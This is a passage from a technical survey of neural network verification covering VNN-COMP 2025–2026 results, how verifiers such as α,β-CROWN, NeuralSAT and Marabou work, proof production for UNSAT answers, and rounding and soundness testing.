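ImageStar works best when a few numbers describe all the permitted changes. If every value in a 224×224 colour image can change independently, the set needs 150,528 generators. After the first layer of VGG-16, each generator has 3.2 million values. The total is 483 billion, the same as for the layer's full matrix, because the generators are in effect the columns of that matrix. Tran and colleagues ran ImageStar on VGG-16 and its larger relative VGG-19, but only for small sets of images derived from adversarial attacks. nnenum and NNV, two of the tools in the 2025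 verification competition, still used the method.

### Verifying a network in pieces

On deep networks, verifiers that run on graphics processors often run out of memory before they reach their time limit. *Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (Duong, Shriver and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with a tool, CoVeNN, that splits a network into subnetworks and verifies them one at a time. The output bounds it proves for one subnetwork become the input range for the next. If the last subnetwork satisfies the property for all inputs in its range, the whole network satisfies it too.

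The first limits are usually too loose, so CoVeNN tries to tighten them. In one example, the initial analysis shows that a unit lies between −5 and 5, but sample inputs run through the subnetwork produce only values between −2 and 2. CoVeNN picks a range in between, from −3 to 3, and runs the verifier to try to prove it. The verifier can prove only −4 to 4, but this tighter range and a similar improvement for a second unit are enough to prove the property. CoVeNN keeps the pieces separate and improves the limits between them, whereas CNN-Abs handles loose limits by restoring units, which enlarges the query.

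Where the network is cut matters especially when it has residual connections, because a cut through the middle of a residual block needs limits on the skipped values as well as on the layer's own output. CoVeNN prioritizes cuts that few values cross, cuts late in the network, and the largest pieces the underlying verifier can handle.

Duong and colleagues tested how much memory α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, another leading verifier, needed for residual networks of increasing depth. With 24 gigabytes available, both handled networks with up to nine residual blocks but ran out of memory on deeper ones. A standard ResNet-50 has 16. On 140 properties of seven networks, CoVeNN verified nearly seven times as many as existing verifiers. The comparison counts only proofs, because CoVeNN answers either UNSAT or "unknown" and never returns a counterexample. It also sets separate limits for each unit at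 a cut, which discards any relationship between the units, so it may fail to prove a true property.

*Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (2026) instead divides the problem between a network and the physical system it controls. A language called Vehicle translates one specification into queries for Marabou and code for a *theorem prover*, a program that checks mathematical proofs. Marabou verifies a property of the network, and the theorem prover uses that property to reason about the system without the network's weights. This simplifies the proof about the system but does not change the size of Marabou's query about the network.

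## How large are the convolutional networks that can be verified today?

At an event in July 2026, the verifier α,β-CROWN proved all 18 robustness properties of VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, most in under half a minute. No tool at the event proved any property of three traffic-sign classifiers with fewer than 2 million parameters each. The number of parameters therefore doesn't reliably indicate whether a network can be verified. How many input values may change, by how much, and how the network was trained matter at least as much.

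Both results come from VNN-COMP, an annual competition for neural network verifiers that began in 2020. Its results are the best evidence available on this question because the organisers run all the tools on the same queries.

### The rules

Researchers propose *benchmarks*, sets of related queries with a time limit for each query. The limits within a benchmark should total at most six hours. Entrants choose among rented cloud machines of equal cost, and the top four tools of 2026 all ran on one with a 24-gigabyte graphics card. Benchmark proposers generate the final queries from a random seed. Entrants must fix their settings before seeing the final queries, so they can tune a tool to a benchmark but not to its exact queries.

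A correct answer scores 10 points, whether it is SAT or UNSAT. A wrong answer loses 150 points, and a timeout scores zero. The organisers then scale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark gets 100. The 18 queries about VGG-16 therefore count as much as 1,080 queries about small sentence classifiers.

A benchmark goes into the regular track, which determines the main ranking, if at least half of the entrants vote for it. Benchmarks with fewer votes go into the extended track, which is ranked separately. In 2025, all four benchmarks that Kaulen and colleagues list with max pooling were in the extended track, so the main ranking did not reflect how well tools verify networks with max pooling. A plausible reason for this placement is that few tools could handle these benchmarks. Only α,β-CROWN solved any of the traffic-sign queries that year. The VGG-16 and traffic-sign benchmarks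 moved to the regular track in 2026.

### How SMT-based tools have ranked

Marabou came second in 2023, solving 594 queries to α,β-CROWN's 721. It fell behind mainly on the larger networks. It did not compete in 2025 or 2026, when the leading SMT-based entrant was NeuralSAT, from George Mason University.

| Tool | 2025 score, of 1,600 | 2026 score, of 2,400 |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,566.9 (1st) | 2,344.0 (1st) |
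| Vibecheck | – | 2,278.6 (2nd) |
| PyRAT | 1,228.4 (3rd) | 1,813.6 (3rd) |
| NeuralSAT | 1,430.2 (2nd) | 1,725.5 (4th) |

α,β-CROWN had the best score, or shared it, on 21 of the 24 regular benchmarks in 2026. NeuralSAT's fall to fourth place owes a lot to wrong answers, which reduced its score on two benchmarks to zero. Without the penalties it would have scored about 1,866 and come third. It also solved nothing on the traffic signs, which were new to the regular track.

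Vibecheck was new in 2026. According to Ladner and colleagues, its developers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding tool. It combines established techniques, including bound propagation, star sets and mixed-integer programming, with a branch-and-bound solver that runs on graphics processors.

Current benchmarks still include the aircraft networks from the original Reluplex experiments, which gives a rough measure of progress. In 2017 Reluplex took 110 hours to check one property on 41 networks and timed out on four others. In 2026 three tools solved all 186 aircraft queries within the limit of 116 seconds per query, and α,β-CROWN took a second or two on most. Some of the speedup comes from better hardware.

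### How α,β-CROWN works

α,β-CROWN follows the same branch-and-bound loop as GenBaB, which is one of its components. The two Greek letters in its name stand for numbers that it adjusts to tighten the bounds.

The α values are the slopes of the lower bounds on ReLUs. Suppose an undecided ReLU has an input $x$ between −1 and 1 and an output $y$. The line $\alpha x$ is a valid lower bound on $y$ for any $\alpha$ from 0 to 1. If the property depends on $y - \tfrac12 x$, whose true minimum is 0, then both $\alpha = 0$ and $\alpha = 1$ give a lower limit of −0.5, while $\alpha = \tfrac12$ gives exactly 0. The verifier improves the slopes for all the ReLUs together by gradient ascent, in small steps like those used to train a network's weights.

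The β values bring in the constraints from splits. Suppose the input to a hidden ReLU is $a - b$, where $a$ and $b$ lie between 0 and 1, and the verifier needs a lower limit on $2a - b$. Without a split, the limit is −1. If the verifier makes the ReLU active, then $a - b \ge 0$, and subtracting a multiple of $a - b$ can only lower the expression:

$$2a - b \;\ge\; 2a - b - \beta\,(a - b) \quad\text{for any } \beta \ge 0.$$

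With $\beta = 1$ the right-hand side is simply $a$, so the limit rises from −1 to 0, which is the true minimum.

Neither step needs a linear programming solver. The calculations are mostly matrix operations, so a graphics processor can work on many sub-queries at once. This explains much of the tool's advantage on convolutional networks, where solving a single linear program can take longer than the whole time limit. For smaller networks, α,β-CROWN can also call a mixed-integer solver.

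In 2025 its developers further improved the search with a method called Clip-and-Verify. It uses the available constraints to remove parts of a sub-query that can't contain a counterexample and to tighten the limits on hidden units. They report that it more than halved the running time in tests on the stability of neural controllers.

### How NeuralSAT works

NeuralSAT keeps the lazy SMT architecture, with a SAT engine and a theory solver. It differs from early SMT-based tools mainly in the theory solver, which calculates bounds on the units from an abstraction of the network. If the bounds rule out a violation, the SAT engine learns a clause that excludes the phases responsible (*conflict-driven clause learning*), as in Planet and PICID.

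A small network shows what a learned clause can save. Let $x$ and $z$ lie between −1 and 1, and let

$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x) - x + 0.1\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z).$$

The first three terms always cancel, so $y$ never exceeds 0.1. The query is whether $y \ge 0.25$ is possible. The triangle relaxations allow $y$ to reach 0.6, so the solver has to split.

Suppose the solver first makes $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ active, a poor choice that leaves the limit at 0.6. It then makes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ active, so $x \ge 0$ and the first three terms cancel in the relaxation too. The limit falls to 0.1, which contradicts the query. This contradiction doesn't depend on the phase of $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$. If the solver detects this, it learns that $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ can't be active anywhere in the search. The inactive case fails in the same way, so the answer is UNSAT after two failed cases. A search without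 learning would have to refute the same two cases again with $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ inactive.

The saving depends on how precisely the solver explains the failure. If it attributes the failure to both phases, the clause excludes only the combination it has just checked, and the search is no faster than ordinary branch and bound.

### Are SMT and branch and bound still different methods?

The difference between SMT-based and branch-and-bound verifiers has become small. Kaulen and colleagues observed in 2025 that the best tools seemed to converge on bound propagation with branch and bound, run on graphics processors, and Ladner and colleagues reached the same conclusion a year later. NeuralSAT's theory solver does much the same job as the bounding step in α,β-CROWN, and choosing a phase in its SAT engine is the same as branching.

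Learning from failures doesn't separate the two approaches either. α,β-CROWN can derive *cutting planes*, which are extra linear inequalities, from sub-queries that it has already refuted. If $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ equal 1 when two units are active and 0 otherwise, and the two can't both be active in a counterexample, then

$$\delta_1 + \delta_2 \le 1.$$

This is a learned clause written as a linear inequality. A SAT engine uses such a clause to rule out phases directly, while a bound-propagation tool can use it to tighten numerical bounds.

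Only the SMT way of organising the search is still useful, particularly for properties with a complicated logical structure. In 2017, Reluplex differed from other SMT solvers by repairing ReLUs within the simplex method. This technique does not appear in the descriptions of any of the top four tools of 2026, and even Marabou had already stopped using it by default.

### Choosing what to split

In the example above, the solver wasted its first split on $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$. A *branching heuristic* is a rule for avoiding such choices. Reluplex split the unit it had repaired most often, and later versions of Marabou chose a unit by its polarity or its effect on the total violation. These rules take little compute, but they measure the benefit of a split only indirectly.

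A more expensive rule is *lookahead*, which tries a split before committing to it. The solver calculates the new bounds for both phases of several candidates and picks the candidate whose worse half improves most:

| Split | Limit on $y$ if active | Limit on $y$ if inactive |
|---|---|---|
| $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Lookahead would choose $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ and finish after one split. But it needs two bound calculations per candidate, so with 10,000 undecided units, a full lookahead would take 20,000 before the first split. In practice, a solver would use a quickly computed score to select a few candidates and look ahead only on those.

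Branching matters because the work depends on how many units are undecided, not just on the function that the network computes. A benchmark called ReluSplitter exploits this. Its software takes an existing network and rewrites it so that it computes the same function with more undecided ReLUs. Consider a unit whose input $h$ always lies between 1 and 3. It is always active and simply passes $h$ on. But $h$ also equals

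$$\mathrm{ReLU}(h - 2) - \mathrm{ReLU}(2 - h) + 2,$$

and here neither ReLU has a known phase. The benchmark includes both fully connected and convolutional networks. In 2025 α,β-CROWN solved 171 of 220 such queries. In 2026 it solved all 120, as did Vibecheck, while NeuralSAT solved 108. The proposers had changed the selection of queries and the time limits, so not all of this improvement is due to better search.

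### Residual networks with up to 3.8 million parameters

The CIFAR-100 benchmark contains two residual networks that sort 32×32 colour images into 100 classes. They have 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters, and the larger one is almost identical to ResNet-18, a standard design. The TinyImageNet benchmark has one similar network with 3.6 million parameters and 200 classes. All three have eight residual blocks, ReLU activations and no max pooling layers. Every input value can change, 3,072 of them for CIFAR-100 and 9,408 for TinyImageNet. Each query has a time limit of 100 seconds.

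These are the numbers of queries that the leading tools solved in 2026, with UNSAT answers first and SAT answers second:

| Tool | CIFAR-100, of 200 | TinyImageNet, of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 160 (127 + 33) | 177 (139 + 38) |
| Vibecheck | 158 (125 + 33) | 178 (139 + 39) |
| NeuralSAT | 137 (104 + 33) | 136 (100 + 36) |
| Bright | 122 (89 + 33) | 140 (104 + 36) |
| PyRAT | 119 (88 + 31) | 110 (75 + 35) |

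Bright is a new branch-and-bound verifier from the University of Kent. The table omits NNV, which solved 105 and 90 queries, because it sometimes uses a method with only probabilistic guarantees.

The leading tools would probably have settled a larger share of queries on a random sample of images. The benchmark's designers removed every image that plain bound propagation could prove robust, which left the harder queries. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entrant that tries an attack and then bound propagation without splits, proved none of them.

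Comparisons between years are less reliable. On CIFAR-100, NeuralSAT's total rose from 112 in 2025 to 137 in 2026, although the two competition reports list the same version of its code. The random selection of images was therefore probably easier in 2026, which could also explain much of the rise in α,β-CROWN's total from 129 to 160. On TinyImageNet, NeuralSAT's total fell from 153 to 136 while α,β-CROWN's rose from 175 to 177, so α,β-CROWN may have improved there.

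### VGG-16 with 138 million parameters

VGG-16 is by far the largest image classifier in the competition. In 2026 α,β-CROWN solved all 18 queries, Vibecheck solved 16, and PyRAT and NeuralSAT solved 15 each. All of these answers were UNSAT. In 2025 α,β-CROWN also solved all 18, one with a counterexample, while nnenum solved 15 and PyRAT 14.

However, some of the queries allow only one randomly chosen pixel to change, while others allow changes to all 150,528 input values. Ladner and colleagues report this range, but not how many pixels can change in each query or by how much.

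A change to one pixel leaves most of VGG-16's ReLUs unaffected. The first layer uses 3×3 kernels, so the pixel influences at most 3 × 3 positions in each of 64 channels, or 576 of the layer's 3.2 million ReLUs. In the second layer, it influences at most 5 × 5 × 64 = 1,600. The affected area grows with each layer, but the layers also shrink. Across the whole network, one pixel can influence at most about 419,000 of the 13.6 million ReLUs, or 3%. The other 97% have constant values, which a verifier can calculate by running the network once. If the change is small, most of the affected ReLUs also keep their phase.

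In 2025 nnenum solved 15 queries, which suggests that many of the queries are of this kind. It ran on a machine without a graphics card and used the ImageStar method, which stores a separate image for each input value that can change. It could hardly have solved that many queries if most of them had involved many thousands of pixels. The running times from 2026 also suggest this, since α,β-CROWN took about nine seconds on most of the first dozen queries.

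Current tools can load a network the size of VGG-16, calculate bounds through all its convolution and pooling layers, and finish within the time limit. But the published results don't show that anyone can prove the network robust to visible changes across a whole photograph.

### The other networks with max pooling

The 2026 competition had four benchmarks with max pooling, across both tracks. α,β-CROWN solved the most queries on each of them, or tied for the most:

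| Benchmark | Parameters | Input values that can change | Proved | Counterexample | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 138 million | 1 to 150,528 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 2,700 to 12,288 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Traffic-sign detector (CCTSDB) | 100,000 | 2 | 11 | 28 | 0 |
| Collins Aerospace | 1.8 million | 1.2 million | 0 | 6 | 0 |

Apart from those for VGG-16, the only proofs are for a network where just two input values can change. On the networks where thousands of input values can change, the tools found many counterexamples but proved no properties. This was the correct result for Collins Aerospace, because all six of its properties were false.

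The traffic-sign classifiers are harder to verify because they are binarized networks that combine max pooling with the sign function, whose jump makes relaxations loose. The queries allow each pixel to change by 1, 3, 5, 10 or 15 units, and most of those with larger changes yield a counterexample within seconds. Eight of the nine unsolved queries come first in their group of five, so they probably involve the smallest change. Robustness is most likely to hold for these queries, but no tool could prove it. By contrast, Marabou proved robustness for many queries on the much smaller XNOR-Net described earlier.

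These results don't show that max pooling itself is the obstacle, because the competition has no pair of networks that differ only in their pooling layers. The residual networks without max pooling also had special training.

### Networks trained to be verifiable

The CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet benchmark networks were trained using a verifier's bounds. The simplest version of this method uses interval arithmetic to calculate, for each training image, lower and upper limits on every class score over all permitted changes to the image. The *loss*, the quantity that training tries to reduce, is then computed for the worst case, in which the correct class gets its lower limit and every other class gets its upper limit. Training on this loss pushes the network towards weights that keep the intervals narrow, which leaves fewer ReLUs undecided and makes the network much easier to verify.

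It also makes the network less accurate, because interval bounds are loose and the training rules out many weights that would have worked well. Newer methods therefore combine the interval loss with the loss on images found by an attack:

$$L = (1 - w)\,L_{\text{attack}} + w\,L_{\text{interval}}.$$

A small $w$ usually gives better accuracy, but it leaves more work for the verifier.

Konstantin Kaulen used a method of this type for a new benchmark in 2026. Six convolutional networks were the basis for it, and Kaulen first ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. "Proved" is the share of all images that the network classified correctly and α,β-CROWN proved robust:

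| Images and size of change | Network | Accuracy | Proved | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

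These results are more informative than most competition results because nobody selected the images by difficulty. α,β-CROWN settled 95% of the 60,000 queries, although every pixel could change. Making the networks verifiable lowers their accuracy, as the accuracy column shows. For changes of 8/255, which are still hard to see in many photographs, the networks classify fewer than 60% of the images correctly, whereas ordinary networks exceed 95% on CIFAR-10. For changes of 2/255, the wide network is slightly more accurate than the standard one, but α,β-CROWN timed out on more than twice as many images.

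For the competition, Kaulen chose 60 of these queries, 18 of which had timed out in the first run. α,β-CROWN solved 38, Vibecheck 33, NeuralSAT 20 and PyRAT 16. Vibecheck found a counterexample in about four seconds for a query that no other tool solved, so a timeout doesn't always mean the answer is hard to find.

### Small changes and few inputs

High success rates on other benchmarks depend on similar restrictions. MetaRoom's convolutional networks recognise objects in a room and have up to 7.4 million parameters. Three tools solved 99 of its 100 queries. But the queries concern tiny camera movements, such as a shift of a hundredth of a millimetre or a rotation of 0.00025 degrees. A robot's camera would move much further between two frames.

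Some very large networks in the competition have very few inputs. One benchmark joins an image generator to a network that estimates the distance to a car. The combined networks have up to 68 million parameters but take only five numbers as input. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck each solved 20 of the 21 queries. With so few inputs, a verifier can split the input ranges instead of the hidden units, and ten rounds of halving divide each range into about a thousand pieces.

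Some convolutional benchmarks have become too easy to be useful for comparing tools. Seven tools solved all 62 queries about networks that predict the remaining life of aircraft components. On a set of malware classifiers with up to 1.5 million parameters, SuperSimple solved 149 of 150 queries without splitting.

### How this compares with networks in use

ResNet-50, a common choice for image recognition, has about 25 million parameters and reads 224×224 images. That is about seven times as many parameters as the largest residual network in the competition and 16 times as many input values as the TinyImageNet one. It also has 16 residual blocks instead of eight, more than α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT could fit into 24 gigabytes of memory in the CoVeNN experiments.

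ResNet-50 has only one max pooling layer, near the start. That layer has 56 × 56 × 64 = 200,704 windows with nine inputs each, while VGG-16 has over seven times as many windows in total. Many later designs have no max pooling and shrink the image with convolutions that move two or more pixels at a time, so an encoding of max pooling would not help verify them.

EfficientNet and ConvNeXt present other difficulties. EfficientNet uses SiLU, and it multiplies each channel by the output of a sigmoid that depends on the whole image, so a verifier also has to bound products of variables. ConvNeXt uses GELU and layer normalisation. None of the convolutional classifiers that Ladner and colleagues describe uses SiLU or GELU. The closest evidence comes from Shi and colleagues, who tested GenBaB on a convolutional GELU network.

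Object detectors are further from practical size. The competition's YOLO benchmark uses a modified YOLOv2 detector, with a much smaller network replacing its main part and the input reduced to 52×52 pixels. The property requires only that at least one predicted box still identifies the object with enough confidence. α,β-CROWN proved 66 of the 72 queries, and Vibecheck and NeuralSAT proved 64 each.

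## Can the solver's answer be trusted once new functions are added?

In the 2023 verification competition, Marabou reported that every property held in a benchmark of small vision transformers. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) reports that these answers were later found to be unsound because of problems in how Marabou used an external solver. No other tool had found a counterexample, so the competition results did not contradict Marabou's answers.

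A user can check a SAT answer by running the counterexample through the network, but an UNSAT answer has no such test. The user has to trust all the code that produced it, and each new type of constraint adds to that code. With max pooling, for example, the code that bounds a window might overlook one of its inputs and exclude outputs that the network can produce, or a case split might omit a phase and leave part of the search space unexplored. Rounding can also make a bound slightly too tight. Any of these errors can cause the solver to return UNSAT for a satisfiable query.

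### What a proof of UNSAT contains

Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*, extended Marabou so that it produces a proof with each UNSAT answer, which a much simpler program can check. The method rests on Farkas' lemma, a theorem about linear constraints. If a set of them has no solution, some weighted sum of them is an obvious contradiction. For example, no $x$ and $y$ satisfy both

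$$y - x \le -1 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 2x - 2y \le 1,$$

because twice the first plus the second gives $0 \le -1$. The weights (2, 1) form a *Farkas vector*. The solver may need many simplex steps to find the weights, but a checker only has to multiply and add.

Marabou stores its constraints as equations plus limits on each variable, so each of its vectors combines the equations into one, $\sum_j c_j x_j = 0$. If the largest value of the left-hand side within the limits is negative, the constraints contradict each other.

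A query that needs case splits has a tree of such proofs, with a Farkas vector at each leaf. A small example is the two-ReLU network for $|x|$, with equations $u^b = x$, $w^b = -x$ and $y = u^f + w^f$. The query is whether $y \ge 1.5$ is possible for $x$ in $[-1, 1]$. The solver splits on $u$, so the tree has two leaves.

If $u$ is active, the split adds $u^b \ge 0$ and $u^b - u^f = 0$. Adding this equation to $x - u^b = 0$ and $u^f + w^f - y = 0$ gives

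$$x + w^f - y = 0.$$

If $w^f \le 0$, the left-hand side is at most $1 + 0 - 1.5 = -0.5$, which is a contradiction. The equations only imply that $w^b = -u^b \le 0$. Deriving $w^f \le 0$ from this also requires the fact that a ReLU outputs zero when its input isn't positive. The proof records this step as a *lemma*, which consists of the bound $w^b \le 0$ with its own Farkas vector, the new bound $w^f \le 0$, and the rule that connects them.

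If $u$ is inactive, $u^f = 0$. Since $w^b = -x \le 1$, a lemma gives $w^f \le 1$. Then $u^f + w^f - y$ is at most $0 + 1 - 1.5 = -0.5$, so this leaf fails too.

The checker confirms that the root matches the original query and that the branches at each split cover every phase of the unit. It then checks each lemma against a fixed list of rules and checks each leaf's vector by arithmetic. Isac and colleagues list five rules for ReLU. A new function needs its own rules, so the checker also grows, but much less than the solver.

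Marabou can tighten thousands of bounds in one run and never use most of them. For each variable, it keeps one vector for the current lower bound and one for the current upper bound, and updates them as the bounds change, rather than keeping a proof of every tightening. The proof tree can still become enormous, because its size depends on the number of splits. A method that always produced short proofs of UNSAT would show that NP = coNP, which is a major open question in complexity theory.

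### What the lemma for max must state

With Marabou's slack variables for max, $a_i = y - x_i \ge 0$, a lower limit on $y$ needs no lemma. These constraints put no upper limit on $y$, however, so the lemma has to supply one:

$$x_1 \le u_1,\ \dots,\ x_k \le u_k \quad\Longrightarrow\quad y \le \max(u_1, \dots, u_k).$$

The max pooling lemma starts from $k$ bounds, rather than one as in the ReLU lemmas above, and each bound needs its own Farkas vector. In the earlier 2×2 window example, the inputs had upper bounds of 1, 1.5, 4 and 3, so $y \le 4$. If a faulty solver overlooked $x_3$, it would conclude that $y \le 3$, and the checker would reject the lemma because the bound on $x_3$ is missing.

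The checker must also find a branch for each of the $k$ inputs. The branch in which $x_1$ is the maximum adds $a_1 \le 0$. In the same window $x_1 \le 1$ and $x_3 \ge 2$, and the equations for $a_1$ and $a_3$ combine to give $x_1 + a_1 - x_3 - a_3 = 0$. The left-hand side is at most $1 + 0 - 2 - 0 = -1$, so a Farkas vector closes this branch without any further rule about max. A sloping upper bound like MaxLin's would need another rule, and the checker would have to recompute the bound's coefficients from limits the proof has already established.

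According to Wu and colleagues, Marabou could in 2024 produce proofs for ReLU, max, sign, absolute value and leaky ReLU, but not for round, clip, sigmoid, tanh or softmax. Similar lemmas should work for round and clip. The sigmoid is harder because its bounds can be irrational. For example, if $x \le 1$, then $\sigma(x) \le \sigma(1)$, but a checker would need a slightly larger fraction in place of $\sigma(1)$, such as 0.7311, and a proof that this fraction is at least $\sigma(1)$.

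### How well proof checking works

Isac and colleagues tested their method on 180 queries about the ACAS Xu aircraft networks. Marabou returned UNSAT for 113 of them, and the proofs had more than 1.46 million leaves in total. The proof checker rejected only 77 leaves, and for 97 of the 113 queries it accepted every leaf. The SMT solver cvc5 then found all 77 rejected leaves to be UNSAT, in under 20 seconds each, so Marabou's answers were right even though its proofs for those leaves were faulty.

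Producing the proofs added 5.7% to the running time on average, and checking them usually took less time than solving the queries. However, the researchers had to turn off some kinds of bound propagation that couldn't yet produce proofs. Marabou's preprocessing also ran before the proof began, so the checker would miss an error there. This matters for new functions because the preprocessor rewrites every piecewise-linear constraint and removes those it finds to be linear.

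The checker could also have bugs. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2024) describes a checker for Marabou's proofs that has been proved sound in the theorem prover Imandra. This checker does not support some basic optimisations, which limits it to small networks.

PICID, the tool that combines Marabou with a modern SAT solver, writes its proofs in Alethe, a standard format for SMT solvers. An independent program called Carcara then checks them in exact arithmetic. If Marabou finds that one of its own Farkas vectors doesn't work, PICID leaves a marked *hole* in the proof. With parallel solving, Isac and colleagues report these results:

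| Benchmark | UNSAT answers | Valid proof | Proof with holes | Invalid proof | Check ran out of time or memory | No proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 110 | 98 | 1 | 0 | 11 | 0 |
| Safety of controllers | 10 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Sentence classifiers | 263 | 216 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 46 |
| Handwritten digits | 215 | 207 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 |

The reported figure of more than 99% valid proofs covers only the 532 checks that finished. Of all 598 UNSAT answers, 88% had a valid proof. Preprocessing had settled the 54 queries without any proof. PICID gave one wrong UNSAT answer in the controller benchmark, on a query for which Marabou found a counterexample. The holes in that proof marked the sub-queries where the error could be. None of the networks had convolutional or pooling layers.

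### Shorter proofs and faster solvers

NeuralSAT also produces proofs, using a method that Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer published in 2025. Its clause learning records which phases caused each failure, and *A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2023) had already suggested building proofs from these records. But NeuralSAT's fast bounding methods are harder to justify step by step. Its proofs are shorter and less detailed, and the checker fills in the missing steps by repeatedly calling a mixed-integer solver. That solver uses floating-point arithmetic, so it can make the same rounding errors as NeuralSAT.

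PICID's developers compared it with NeuralSAT on ACAS Xu, the only benchmark for which they managed to generate NeuralSAT's proofs. NeuralSAT was faster and gave 135 UNSAT answers to PICID's 110, but it left more of its answers unchecked. Only 58 of the 135 had a proof that passed its check. For another 22, the check ran out of time or memory, and the remaining 55 had no proof.

Two other papers aim to make proofs smaller. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) supplied the algorithm PICID uses to remove lemmas that no contradiction depends on. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) bases its two-part proofs, described earlier, on the proof-producing version of Marabou. If CNN-Abs has cut a convolutional network at a pooling layer, the proof that the abstraction is sound would have to justify the bounds at the cut, including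 those on max.

A more radical option is to prove the verifier itself correct. Rocq-NN-Roll, a verifier published in 2026, was proved correct in the theorem prover Rocq. According to Isac and colleagues, it can only handle networks with a few neurons.

### Rounding errors

Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits. In 32-bit arithmetic, $10^8 + 1$ rounds to $10^8$, so $(10^8 + 1) - 10^8$ gives 0, while $(10^8 - 10^8) + 1$ gives 1. Processors may add the same numbers in different orders, so a network's output can differ slightly from one machine to another.

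Rounding causes two separate problems. Rounding errors in the solver can make an UNSAT answer wrong, which an exact proof checker would catch. But even a checked proof applies to an ideal network that computes with real numbers, and the network in use rounds, so a property that holds by a tiny margin in the ideal network may fail in the one in use.

Some functions are more sensitive to rounding errors than others. If every input to a max or ReLU unit is off by at most $10^{-7}$, so is the output. With the sign function, rounding an input of $-10^{-7}$ to 0 changes the output from −1 to 1. A solver can guard against its own rounding errors by always rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up. PyRAT's developers state that their tool is sound under floating-point arithmetic when it runs on an ordinary processor.

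The organisers of the 2025 competition ran into the problem directly. Kaulen and colleagues report counterexamples that violated a property on one machine but not on another. They therefore scored the results twice, first accepting a counterexample only if it violated the property exactly on the competition's machine, and then allowing a tolerance of $10^{-6}$. The table gives the number of incorrect results in the regular track under each rule, and the number for 2026 from Ladner and colleagues:

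| Tool | 2025, no tolerance | 2025, tolerance of $10^{-6}$ | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 | 2 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 | 94 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 | 1 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| nnenum | 0 | 0 | 58 |
| α,β-CROWN | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The looser rule produced more errors because it accepted more counterexamples, which contradicted other tools' UNSAT answers. For each tool, the rise in errors equals the fall in accepted UNSAT answers. Many of the rejected UNSAT answers may have been right, since a tolerance can make a property that holds count as failing. SobolBox is a special case because it samples inputs instead of computing guaranteed bounds, and its developer describes its UNSAT answers as unsound. The error counts also include SAT answers without a valid counterexample, so not every error is a false proof.

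In 2026 the organisers changed the rule again, so a counterexample's input now has to satisfy the constraints exactly. If its output misses the required violation by at most $10^{-4}$, the tool still gets its points, but the result can't count against a tool that answered UNSAT. A longer-term goal is to require proofs for all UNSAT answers.

### Queries with a hidden counterexample

The competition's organisers can detect a false UNSAT only if some tool finds a counterexample or they already know the answer. SoundnessBench supplies queries with known answers. It has 26 networks, including convolutional networks and vision transformers, with 206 planted counterexamples.

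To plant a counterexample, Zhou and colleagues choose a random change to an input, within the permitted size, and a random wrong label. They train the network to give that label to the changed input while classifying all other nearby inputs correctly. The wrong label's score only has to be slightly higher than the correct one's, because a larger margin would make the counterexample easier to find. To keep the other nearby inputs correctly classified, they train on changes found by attacks in several recent rounds, since training only on the newest ones tended to undo earlier progress. Finally, they discard any planted counterexample that a stronger attack finds or that the trained network still classifies correctly. They also include queries without planted counterexamples, so that developers can't assume every answer is SAT.

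The benchmark exposed bugs in α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT. A tool that passes may still have faults elsewhere, because its networks use only ReLU, sigmoid and tanh activations. The version in the 2026 competition has 60 queries about two networks with convolutions and ReLUs but no pooling, so it wouldn't reveal a wrong bound for max.

Edoardo Manino designed SAT ReLU, another 2026 benchmark with known answers, by translating 100 logical formulas into networks with a single hidden layer, using constructions inspired by the original Reluplex paper. Half of the formulas are satisfiable and half are not, so the benchmark can expose both false proofs and false alarms. Its networks also contain only ReLUs.
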